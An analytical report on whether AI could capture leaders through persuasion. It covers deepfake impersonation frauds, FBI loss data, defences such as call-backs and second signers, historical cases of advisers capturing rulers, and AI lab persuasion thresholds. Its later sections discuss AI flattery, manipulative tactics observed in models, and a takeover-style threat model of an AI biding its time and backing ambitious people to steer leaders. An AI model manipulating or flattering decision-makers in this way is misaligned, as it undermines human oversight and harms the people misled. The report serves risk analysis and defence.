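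The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials. The criminals tried to build rapport before gaining access to personal accounts, according to *Deepfake voice*, a guide by the security company Avatier. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that someone had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. The impostor asked one person for a list of people the president could pardon and another for a cash transfer. Some of those contacted became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Donald Trump that Wiles could have answered herself.

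In June 2025, an impostor copied the voice of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable, the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts. An official told the Associated Press the attempts had failed. No financial loss has come to light from either the Wiles or the Rubio impersonation.

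Other impostors have had more success. A man who thought he was on a Zoom call with Singapore's prime minister lost US$3.8 million, according to *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026). *Suspicious reports surge 'significantly' due to scams and AI-driven fraud* (Boffa, 2026) reports that criminals now use AI to impersonate politicians and central bankers and ask for payments, according to Italy's financial intelligence unit. Criminals use the same method on the general public, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI warning about such fraud before the November midterm elections.

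These cases can't show how often impersonation works. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about both losses and narrow escapes. Molesini resigned in March 2026, citing personal reasons, and the fraud became public only in September. Other banks may have lost money without outsiders finding out, and many more executives may have hung up and never mentioned the call.

### What the official loss figures count

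The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from victims. Its report for 2025 was the first to give a separate total for those that mention AI.

| Category, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
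| Government impersonation | $797.9 million |

The figures for each type of crime come from IC3. Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal uses a false or stolen business identity to obtain a payment. The AI row overlaps with the others because a single complaint can describe an investment fraud and also mention AI.

PPC Land reports that 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and that these accounted for 4.3% of losses. Of the $893 million lost in these cases, $632 million went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The remaining $261 million covers every other kind of fraud in the AI-related complaints, including fake executives and fake officials.

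The true total could be much higher. The FBI says its figure may be too low, and victims who never learn that a voice was artificial can't report that AI was used. But a report that mentions AI doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos among the uses of AI that the FBI describes. These contribute to fraud in different ways. A false document, for example, may only support a story that a human criminal has already told.

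The total also combines losses from messages written for one executive with losses from messages sent to a million people, and companies' losses with pensioners'. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to all types of internet crime, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, but a victim's age is a poor guide to their power. Because the FBI counts financial losses, the total would not include a case in which an impostor got a senator to reveal a secret.

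One successful fraud on a powerful person can cost as much as thousands of ordinary ones. The transfers from Fideuram came to about $108 million before any recovery, an eighth of the total losses reported in US complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. The average such complaint involved about $40,000.

### A borrowed identity is not a changed conviction

The fraudsters only had to make Molesini believe that the request was real. He presumably already thought that he should help Intesa's chief executive, Messina, with an urgent transaction. He trusted Messina because of their working relationship.

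The Arup employee would have stopped at once if he had learned who was really speaking. Even when the sums are large, frauds like these are only weak evidence that AI could persuade a powerful person without a false identity. They do not require superhuman persuasion, since an ordinary request was enough once it came in the right voice. Fraudsters deceived governments with false identities long before AI existed.

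The cases are better evidence that powerful people can be reached. Staff, secretaries and security officers did not stop impostors from getting messages to a bank chairman, senators and foreign ministers. Persuading key individuals requires reaching them, which is easy if a phone number is enough. But most of the officials who received a false message in 2025 seem to have done nothing harmful as a result.

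Some frauds come closer to persuasion because they build trust in someone the victim has never met. In a romance scam, the victim may exchange messages with an invented partner for weeks before the scammer mentions money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and told them both were human. Participants trusted the AI more. When the partners made a request at the end, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

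Those percentages represent ten people and four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The AI also needed a false identity, since participants thought they had met a person, but it earned their trust itself instead of impersonating a colleague they already trusted. Calling back to verify the partner's identity offers no protection here, because there is no real person to call.

### Call-backs and second signatures

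The simplest defence against impersonation is to contact the supposed sender another way. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees (roughly $1,000) to a caller who sounded like an acquaintance with a relative in hospital. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real acquaintance. Seth advises people to end such a call and ring back on a number already saved in their phone. A number given in the message is unsafe because the fraudster may answer it.

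A call-back works however good the imitation is. Artificial voices will become harder to detect by ear each year, but a better copy of Messina's voice would not stop the real Messina from answering his phone and saying that he had asked for nothing. But fraudsters discourage call-backs by claiming that a matter is urgent or secret, and an employee may be afraid to question the chief executive. A company can make checking easier by requiring a call-back for every large payment, so that making one doesn't imply suspicion.

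Banks are also adding in-app confirmations, delays and second approvers for large transfers, according to *Deepfake Attack* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. A second approver helps only if that person checks the request independently. If a false request would fool one approver in ten, it would fool two independent approvers one time in a hundred, but it would still succeed one time in ten if the second always signs when the first has signed. At Fideuram, more than one person was involved because the finance department had to arrange the transfers, but the order came from the chairman.

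Somebody outside the conversation can also stop a payment. An 85-year-old retired doctor, one of those who clicked in the trial with older volunteers, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Czybik and colleagues recommend assuming that some employees will click on phishing emails and limiting the damage. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and restricting each employee to a few files means that a compromised account exposes only those files. The researchers also recommend training, but note that studies disagree about how much it helps.

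AI can also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, an office worker who receives 60 genuine emails a day would see nine false warnings and might soon ignore them. Heiding and Lermen prefer digital identity systems that prove who sent a message, because a fraudulent email and an honest one can contain the same words.

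If an AI adviser openly convinces a chairman to make a transfer, identity checks can't stop it, but requiring an independent second signature still could, because the AI or the chairman would also have to convince the second signer. Approval rules in states and companies therefore matter even without impersonation.

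## Historical cases of leaders captured by one adviser or fraudster

Long before AI, people with no official power gained strong influence over presidents, monarchs and company heads. Unlike fraudsters who copy an executive's voice, they used their own names and earned the leader's trust themselves. In the most extreme cases, the leader is captured, and contrary advice no longer changes the leader's mind.

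Historians, courts and official inquiries have examined six famous cases. Two technical frauds, a fusion reactor in Argentina and an oil detector in France, are the clearest examples of capture. The other four involve Rasputin, a South Korean president's friend, a Soviet agronomist and an Iraqi informant. In these, it is harder to tell whether the adviser led the ruler or justified what the ruler already planned to do.

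### Richter's fusion reactor

In August 1948 Kurt Tank, a German aircraft designer who was building a jet fighter for Argentina, introduced President Juan Perón to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who hoped to produce cheap energy by nuclear fusion. Perón had dropped an earlier atomic programme in 1947 under international pressure, but he still wanted atomic energy. He also wanted a scientific triumph for what he called the New Argentina.

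Comastri (2009), in *Lógica y límites de la política de transferencia científico-tecnológica del peronismo*, quotes Perón's account of an early meeting with Richter. Richter told him that a programme like the American one would cost about six billion dollars, while fusion would cost very little but needed two or three discoveries and might fail. He asked whether Perón dared to try. Richter was fairly candid about the risk. Perón said he now knew a good deal about fusion because Richter had explained it so well.

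Argentina had physicists who could have assessed the plan and corrected that impression, but according to Comastri none attended this meeting or any other in the next three years. More than 1,000 professors had lost or left their posts after Perón purged the universities, and most physicists wanted nothing to do with his government. Pedro Iraolagoitía, a naval officer who later supervised the project, told Perón that there were "no Peronist physicists in this country".

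Richter kept other people away too, and he gave no data even to Perón. After a fire in his first laboratory, which he blamed on saboteurs, he demanded a safer site, and the government built him one on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake. More than a hundred men put up buildings to his specifications, tore them down and rebuilt them elsewhere. He kept dismissing staff as suspected spies, until his team was a couple of German assistants, some soldiers and an Italian bricklayer. ANCEFN, Argentina's academy of sciences, records that he also refused to train Argentine students.

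On 16 February 1951 Richter announced that he had achieved fusion. A technician suggested that a tilted photographic plate had produced the crucial measurement, but Richter refused to repeat the experiment. In March Perón announced the result to the world's press. He promised energy "sold in half-litre bottles, like milk", according to *Proyecto Huemul*, an article by the international fusion project ITER. Foreign physicists were scornful. Time's *Science* reported that few American physicists had heard of Richter and that a former teacher vaguely remembered him as a so-so student. But by then Perón had staked his own reputation on the project, and admitting a mistake would have humiliated him.

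Perón's wife Eva opposed the project without success. In February 1952 the colonel in charge of it told Perón that either he or Richter had to go, and Perón let the colonel go. Iraolagoitía, who replaced him, also came to doubt Richter and finally persuaded Perón to order an inspection.

The inspectors watched the reactor run for a few days that September. The physicist José Balseiro calculated that fusion needed about 40 million degrees, at least 400 times the temperature of Richter's electric arc. *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* (Luzuriaga, 2005) translates part of the report by the engineer Mario Bancora, who identified the apparatus as a "singing arc", a type of device invented about 50 years earlier. Its electrical disturbances set off Geiger counters, so it appeared to produce radiation. Bancora built one in his own laboratory and got the same readings without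 any fusion.

Soldiers occupied the island in November 1952. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) carried an unconfirmed report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs. Richter had kept Perón's support for over four years. The project cost about $15 million at the time, though ITER puts the cost at close to 250 million in 2011 euros.

Scholars still disagree about whether Richter was an impostor or a crank. Luzuriaga thinks Richter deceived himself, because he did no follow-up experiments. If so, Perón could have looked for signs of dishonesty and found none.

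### The aircraft that smelled oil

After the oil shock of 1973, the French government wanted secure oil supplies, and its state oil company, Elf, had few large fields. Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count, and Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian television repairman, offered a machine that could supposedly detect oil from the air. Lobster's *Pinay 2*, an article in a small magazine about covert politics, names the lawyer Jean Violet, a former French intelligence operative, as their go-between. Elf signed a secret contract in May 1976, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing learned of it the next month.

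AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, describes how the inventors avoided scrutiny. They would not let Elf's engineers examine the equipment, which they said emitted dangerous radiation or was too secret to show. When questions became awkward, they threatened to sell it to the Americans. They also said it could find submarines, and the state then classified it as a military secret.

Elf tested the machine, but the test could not distinguish detecting oil from copying existing maps. The inventors flew the machine over known oil fields, and it printed maps that closely matched Elf's own. Someone inside Elf had given them the company's maps, which they had loaded into the machine beforehand.

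Drilling in new places was a fairer test, and the machine failed it. A well in south-western France reached 4,483 metres in 1977 and found nothing, and the inventors said it was in the wrong spot. Elf's geologists opposed a second well, in South Africa, because they doubted that the area held any oil. Elf drilled it anyway, which took nearly 600 days and cost 100 million francs. The drill got stuck about 1,500 metres below the depth where oil had been predicted, and the inventors said Elf should have gone 200 metres deeper. Elf signed another contract in June 1978.

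The fraud was exposed under a new head of Elf, Albin Chalandon, who found that the tests had not produced a single usable result. In May 1979 he brought in the nuclear physicist Jules Horowitz. Bonassoli said the machine could detect a metal ruler through a wall. Horowitz took the ruler into the next room and bent it into an L, and the machine printed a straight line. Elf still drilled into volcanic rock in Spain in July 1980, at a site selected using the aircraft. The exploration permits required a well, which may be why Elf went ahead.

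Secrecy then protected the people who had been fooled. State auditors wrote a report in January 1981, but the public heard of the affair only in December 1983, from the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné*. Time's *France* (1984) reports that the chief auditor had shredded his three copies when he retired, and that the former prime minister Raymond Barre still wanted secrecy "for defense reasons". Barre told Le Monde (1984) that publishing the report was a grave error. In a finance report, the French Sénat regretted that nobody had corrected the company results given to parliament, which concealed some of the spending.

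Lobster says Elf spent about $120 million and recovered half, while Time puts the cost at more than $150 million and AAPG cites a range from $50 million to $250 million. No court punished either inventor.

### Rasputin and Choi Soon-sil

Grigory Rasputin offered the Russian imperial couple comfort and prayer, whereas Richter and the oil inventors sold machines that an expert could test. Rasputin was a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man. He met Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in November 1905 through two princesses who had married into the imperial family. The couple's only son had haemophilia, and doctors could do little for him. Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers stopped the bleeding. The family kept the illness secret, so most Russians could not understand why Rasputin was welcome at the palace.

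Prime ministers, churchmen, the president of the Duma (the Russian parliament) and Alexandra's sister all warned against Rasputin, but Alexandra treated the warnings as slander. His political influence seems to have peaked after September 1915, when Nicholas left to command the army and Alexandra took a large part in governing. In her letters to Nicholas, she passed on advice about ministers from Rasputin, whom she called "our Friend", and Russia had four prime ministers in about 17 months. A group led by Prince Felix Yusupov murdered Rasputin in December 1916, and the monarchy fell less than three months later.

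Historians dispute how far Rasputin caused any of this. Nicholas went to war in 1914 against Rasputin's advice. In November 1916 Nicholas decided to dismiss the interior minister, Alexander Protopopov, and asked Alexandra to keep Rasputin out of the matter. She visited Nicholas at headquarters, and Protopopov stayed. The episode shows Alexandra's power over Nicholas more clearly than Rasputin's, since she had her own reasons to want a loyal minister. The biographer Douglas Smith argues that what people believed about Rasputin mattered as much as what he did. Soldiers and politicians who thought a debauched peasant was running Russia lost respect for the tsar, whether or not it was true.

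Choi Soon-sil had an even older connection with Park Geun-hye, who became president of South Korea in 2013. After an assassin killed Park's mother in 1974, Choi's father, the leader of a religious sect, befriended Park and reportedly said he could pass on messages from her mother. In 1979 the head of the intelligence service killed Park's father, the country's ruler. Park later fell out with her brother and sister, who in 1990 asked the then president to free her from the Choi family's influence. Choi Soon-sil remained one of the few people Park trusted.

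Choi had no government post, but Park sent her confidential documents and let her edit speeches. Large companies paid 77.4 billion won, nearly $70 million, to two foundations under Choi's influence. In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported finding draft speeches on a tablet Choi had used. Parliament impeached Park that December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed her in March 2017. The judges found that Park had concealed Choi's role and abused the presidency to help her. Both women went to prison. Park received a pardon in December 2021.

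The criminal courts convicted Park of taking bribes together with Choi, so they treated her as an accomplice rather than a victim. She may have depended on Choi emotionally but still known what she was doing. The case is good evidence that a private friend can become deeply involved in a modern democratic government without most officials knowing, but weaker evidence that Choi changed Park's mind about important policies.

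### Lysenko and Stalin

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist from a peasant family, became famous in the late 1920s for treating seeds with cold and moisture, which he said would raise harvests. He rejected genetics and taught that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. Stalin's collectivisation of farms had led to famine, and the regime wanted quick results from practical men. Stalin had also believed since his youth that acquired traits could be inherited. At a farming congress in 1935, he interrupted Lysenko's speech to shout "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

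Many scientists objected publicly. Soviet geneticists, some of the best in the world, debated Lysenko at conferences in 1936 and 1939. The police arrested the most prominent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Stalin rebuked Yuri Zhdanov, a young party official responsible for science, for criticising Lysenko in a lecture. That August Lysenko announced that the party's leadership had approved his doctrine. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs.

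Stalin edited Lysenko's speech himself. The historian Kirill Rossianov, who studied the draft, found that Stalin had struck out a passage that called all science class-based and written a mocking question about mathematics in the margin. A ruler captured by his adviser would probably not correct the adviser's doctrine, so Stalin more likely used Lysenko to impose a view of biology he already liked.

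Lysenko's influence outlived Stalin, who died in 1953, because Nikita Khrushchev also supported him. Lysenko lost his institute only in 1965, the year after Khrushchev fell from power. Nobody can say exactly how much food the country lost because of his methods, since bad weather and collective farming also reduced harvests. The damage to Soviet biology lasted for a generation.

### Curveball and the Iraq war

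Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and told its intelligence service that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans but would not let them question him. The Americans gave him the code name "Curveball". In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council, and the invasion of Iraq began the following month.

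He never met President George W. Bush, but his story reached the top of the US government through two countries' intelligence services. It looked more solid at each step, because an official reading a summary in Washington could not see how much of it came from one man. A presidential commission confirmed in 2005 that he was the source of nearly all of it.

People who knew more about Curveball had raised doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said he had passed on a German warning that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the agency's director, said the warning never reached him. An American official who had met Curveball objected before Powell's speech. According to a 2004 Senate report, a senior CIA officer replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. American agencies withdrew his reports in 2004, after inspectors in Iraq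 found none of the laboratories he had described.

That reply is the best argument against calling this a case of capture. If the decision was already made, Curveball gave the government material for persuading other people. The opposing argument is that his reports made the agencies more certain in their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons, which members of Congress had when they voted on the war in October 2002. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed, but nobody can say what share of those deaths, if any, to attribute to him.

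### The conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in accounts of these cases: the leader already wanted to believe, the matter was secret, the leader was isolated from critics, and no rival expert could both examine the adviser's claims and report to the leader.

| Case | What the leader wanted | Secrecy | Isolation from critics | Rival expert with access | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
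| Richter, 1948–52 | Cheap energy and prestige | Yes | Mostly | Not until 1952 | An inspection |
| Oil-sniffing aircraft, 1976–79 | Oil for France | Yes | Partly | Not until 1979 | A new head of Elf and a bent ruler |
| Rasputin, 1905–16 | A healthy heir | About the illness | Partly | Doctors, but they had no cure | Murder |
| Choi, 2013–16 | A trusted friend | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Press reports and impeachment |
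| Lysenko, 1935–53 | Better harvests | No | No | Yes, until the arrests | Outlasted Stalin |
| Curveball, 2000–04 | A case against Iraq | Yes | Partly | Not to the man himself | No laboratories in Iraq |

In all six cases the leader already wanted to believe, but this condition is too easy to meet. Almost every government wants cheap energy and good harvests, and almost every parent wants a sick child to recover. Historians who know the outcome can also search a leader's past for a wish that fits.

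Lysenko's case shows that an adviser can capture a leader without secrecy. Newspapers celebrated him, his critics answered him in public, and Stalin was not isolated from those critics as Park was from hers. A dictator who can arrest opposing experts does not need to hide from them. In Argentina and France, where the experts stayed free, secrecy had much of the same effect as arrest because it kept them away from the machines.

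The importance of a rival expert has the best evidence, because the timing in two of the cases supports it. Perón backed Richter for four years, but the project ended about eleven weeks after physicists and engineers saw the reactor. Horowitz exposed the oil detector as a fraud after only a moment with it. In both cases, though, the leadership had begun to doubt before it let the expert in. The colonel at Huemul and Elf's geologists had objected earlier without success, so experts seem to have succeeded only once somebody powerful was ready to listen.

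Experts also help more when the adviser's claim can be tested. Horowitz could bend a ruler, but no test could show Alexandra that prayer had not saved her son, who did sometimes recover after Rasputin prayed. Much of the advice leaders receive about wars, rivals and appointments is closer to Rasputin's than to Richter's, because nobody can see what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently.

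### The approaches that failed

These six cases show that a leader can be captured, but they can't be used to estimate how often attempts succeed, because failed attempts are rarely recorded. Heads of government receive offers from inventors, prophets and self-appointed strategists all the time, and a secretary who throws away a letter rarely leaves a record of it. If the six successes came from ten serious attempts, the success rate was 60%. If they came from 10,000, it was 0.06%.

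The same gap weakens the list of conditions. Even if every captured leader wanted to believe, most leaders who turned a fraudster away may have wanted to believe just as much. To find out which conditions make a difference, historians would need a sample of attempts that includes failures and was chosen without regard to outcome.

A few failed attempts are known because the same people later succeeded elsewhere. Before they reached Elf, Villegas and Bonassoli had offered a similar machine for finding water. An American, Crosby Kelly, said he would pay only after it had been proven to work. The Italian industrialist Carlo Pesenti invested, then withdrew at the end of 1975 because of the cost. According to Lobster, the South African government was also unimpressed. During the war, German officials did not pursue a fusion proposal that Richter had sent them. Comastri notes that Richter kept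 visiting the American embassy while he worked for Perón and never hid his wish for a laboratory in the United States, but he did not get one.

In these comparisons, the target changes while the persuader's skill stays roughly the same. Elf would have stopped the affair if it had demanded proof as Kelly did. But the comparisons involve only a handful of attempts, and the inventors changed their pitch between them, from finding water to finding oil, when the price of oil rose.

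Some successful captures are also missing from the record. If JTBC had not found the tablet, Park might have finished her term with Choi's role still hidden. A leader who depends completely on a competent adviser may look well advised, and historians have little reason to investigate unless something goes wrong. The record could therefore make capture look more or less common than it is.

### Skill or fit

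One conclusion these cases support is that capturing a powerful person does not require superhuman persuasion, even by the lowest standard, which is outperforming an average person. A television repairman and an obscure physicist did it with an introduction, a secret and a target who had money to spend. An AI adviser that a leader consults every day would start with better access than either of them had.

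The other conclusion is that the leaders largely brought about their own capture. Out of everyone who wanted their attention, they picked the person who offered what they already wanted, and then protected that person from criticism. On this reading, the persuader's skill mattered less than how well the offer matched the leader's wishes. Richter's manner put off many of the physicists who dealt with him, and it would probably have failed with a president who did not already want atomic power.

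Fit explains more of the evidence, including the failed approaches and Stalin's pencil marks on Lysenko's speech. It also explains why the advisers had far more influence over how a leader pursued a goal than over which goal the leader chose. Rasputin could help a candidate become a minister but could not keep Russia out of the war. Elf already wanted oil, and Villegas and Bonassoli got it to drill through volcanic rock to find it.

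If fit with a leader's wishes matters most, greater eloquence might give an AI little extra influence over leaders who don't want what it advises. But Richter could offer only one thing, whereas a chatbot can infer what each user wants and offer that, and current chatbots flatter people without being told to. Such a system would win trust easily, but turning a leader against a goal they cared about would be much harder. It could still do great damage by influencing how the leader pursues that goal, because a president determined to win a war may accept a terrible plan for winning it.

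## Arguments and safety tests on how far persuasion can go

Some writers expect future AI to persuade better than any human ever has, so it might win over leaders whom human advisers and fraudsters such as Rasputin and Richter could not have. Sceptics think the best human persuaders are already near the limit of what talk can achieve. No experiment has settled the dispute, but recent data bear on several of the arguments.

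### Are the best humans near the limit?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, tentatively predicts that a superintelligent AI could persuade better than any human. He sees persuasion as an ordinary skill that some people learn from fewer social encounters than others, and he expects such an AI to learn it faster still. Even if the AI never surpassed the best humans at any one style, he argues, it could combine Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's ability to inspire devotion. It might also persuade someone unmoved by Jobs's style by using that of their favourite writer.

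Some of these strengths may not transfer to a machine, since Jobs had products to show people and Bismarck had an army. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the same words have a different effect when they come from a big, frightening man, a small child or an AI.

Alexander also thinks, on statistical grounds, that it would be a crazy coincidence if the most charismatic human were exactly at the natural limit of charisma. If charisma follows a bell curve, the top score depends on how many people there are, not on a natural limit. The most charismatic person should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average among the 8 billion people alive, and about 6.7 among the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. If humans had reached a limit, many talented people would be bunched together just below it, as athletes would be if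 nobody could run faster than 15 miles an hour.

This is a good argument that some room exists above the best human, but it doesn't show how much.

The evolutionary argument for a nearby limit is that humans have needed to win allies and partners for as long as they have talked. Evolution may therefore have pushed human skill at persuasion much closer to its limit than skill at mathematics, which was of little use to our ancestors. However, evolution also favoured people who could resist persuasion, so persuaders may have improved without succeeding more often. Physical limits also constrained evolution, since people speak and type slowly and can hold only one conversation at a time.

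The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough test of both arguments. Within each group of human persuaders, individuals' effects differed little, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With that standard deviation, a debater six standard deviations above the elite average would have an effect of 12.5 percentage points, still below the AI's 13.9. The winners of the persuasion tournament seem to have varied more. The researchers' model implies that about one in 1,100 people like them would beat the AI, or about 900 in a country with a million such people. This estimate extrapolates a normal distribution far beyond the 87 winners who took part, but it means that the AI may not have surpassed the best humans even at this task.

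When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Champion debaters and leading AI models therefore reached about the same level by different means, which looks like the bunching that Alexander says a limit would produce. But the limit may apply only to short text chats, not to persuasion in general. The result fits the idea that humans are near the limit for a given number of words, and that AI outperforms them by producing more words.

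The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

### Rehearsing against a simulated target

An AI that could simulate a president accurately might test a thousand versions of a conversation to find the most persuasive one, whereas a human adviser usually gets one attempt. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that this would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem.

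Simulating people accurately is difficult. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro talk to both real and simulated people, and it used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated ones. The researchers think this was probably because the simulated people behaved differently in conversation. A persuader that rehearsed with simulated people could learn tactics that fail on real ones. A simpler form of rehearsal, drafting several replies and sending the most promising one, made leading commercial models only slightly more persuasive.

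Training a persuader is also harder than training a chess program, because a chess game produces a result within minutes, while it may take months to learn whether someone has really changed their mind. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, partly because transcripts with persuasion results attached could help someone train a persuasive model. A company that sells products through a popular chatbot would have less trouble getting such data, because it could see every day which conversations led to a purchase. It is unclear whether skills learned from selling products would also work for persuading a military general.

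An AI also never gets tired, which would help it in a campaign lasting months. But this probably didn't explain the AI's lead in the experiments, since the human persuaders showed no sign of fatigue from one conversation to the next.

### Vigilant listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. Anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so humans evolved to check claims against what they already know and to consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He thinks this is why most propaganda persuades few people who were not already inclined to agree.

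People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

This is weaker evidence against Mercier than it seems. The participants had little reason to be careful, because being wrong about a policy in a survey had no consequences for them. They also knew almost nothing about the persuader, so the experiment hardly tested how well people judge sources. By contrast, a finance minister listening to a bank's lobbyist knows what the lobbyist wants.

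Vigilance about sources could even work in an AI's favour. Someone who trusts advisers with a good record and no obvious interest in the outcome might reasonably trust an AI that had been right for a year. If it then gave harmful advice on one important question, its record would make the advice harder to doubt.

### Luck, timing and repeated attempts

Famous persuaders may owe much of their success to circumstances, in which case even a perfect persuader would often fail. Few politicians have risen from obscurity to power more than once, so it is hard to tell a great talent from someone who suited the moment. Sceptics make a similar point about sales, where finding the right customers and making many attempts may matter more than eloquence.

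*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that luck cannot fully explain how dictators gain power, because they tend to be unusually hungry for it and some wrote down their plans years in advance. This is weak evidence, since the post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Its better reply is that an AI could wait for the right moment, as Lenin did until the First World War gave him an opening. It could also support several ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

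That plan works less well if people learn from failed attempts. The post begins with a conversation in which a friend of its author argued that societies push back, whereas software stays the same until someone repairs it. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of ten officials. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each failure puts the remaining officials on guard and halves the AI's chance with the next one, the chance of at least one success is only 19%, and further attempts hardly increase it.

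Officials can adapt only to persuasion attempts they know about. A failed propaganda campaign is public, but a minister who rejects an AI's advice in private may never mention it, or may not realise that the AI was trying to persuade them. Adaptation should therefore protect the public better than it protects isolated leaders.

The post also argues that an AI would not need anything like hypnosis, because the obvious first targets, the heads of AI companies, expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards systems they helped to build. This resembles the historical cases, in which leaders mostly fell for someone who offered what they already wanted. But the post supports the claim with impressions of particular executives rather than evidence. These executives also see more reports of AI misbehaviour than almost anyone else and employ people to look for it.

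### From short chats to months of contact

The AI's measured lead depends on people reading its long messages, which participants in the experiments had agreed to spend time on. A president with ten minutes between meetings might read only two paragraphs, which would remove most of the AI's advantage in volume. A well-briefed president would also have heard many of the arguments before.

The constraint is much looser over several months. An adviser that made a dozen claims in each daily briefing would make more than 1,000 in about four months without writing a long message. The few experiments on repeated conversations do not establish whether the effects of those claims would accumulate.

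Making models larger seems unlikely to produce a persuader that almost nobody can resist. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models brought sharply diminishing returns in the persuasiveness of single messages. The gains from size in conversation were also modest. Changes in training can increase persuasiveness more, but nobody has published a trial of a model trained to persuade one person over months of contact.

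An average over thousands of strangers says little about such contact, for several reasons:

- Participants usually discussed each issue once. The data therefore can't distinguish someone who is always easy to persuade from someone who happened to be receptive that day. This hardly matters for an average, but it matters a great deal for a prediction about one president.
- Both sides learn over time. The AI finds out which arguments work, while the president finds out where the AI tends to be wrong.
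- The human persuaders were strangers too. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as a chief of staff who has worked with the president for ten years.

Some of an AI adviser's influence might come from competence and control over information rather than persuasive skill, and a natural limit on persuasion would not limit that influence. Human experts who advise governments are often biased towards their own field, and democracies survive this because politicians hear several experts and do much of the thinking themselves. An AI adviser that also summarised the other experts' memos would decide which objections reached the politician. If its work was good, the politician might stop reading the originals to save time.

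### OpenAI's threshold and its removal

Developers have to decide how persuasive a model can become before they treat it as dangerous. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical. It committed not to release a model that remained above Medium after safeguards, or to continue developing one that remained above High.

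OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as Medium in 2024, which roughly meant that it was as persuasive as typical human writing. By 2026, AI was beating expert human persuaders in text conversations. That is well above typical human writing but far below the Critical standard of convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest. Under the old rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether such models were High and so needed stronger safeguards before release.

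It did not have to, because it had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. One of its new criteria for a tracked risk is that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. A gradual shift in public opinion fits this criterion poorly, but a war that an AI talked a leader into starting would easily meet it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "Critical Capability Level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says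 it may change substantially.

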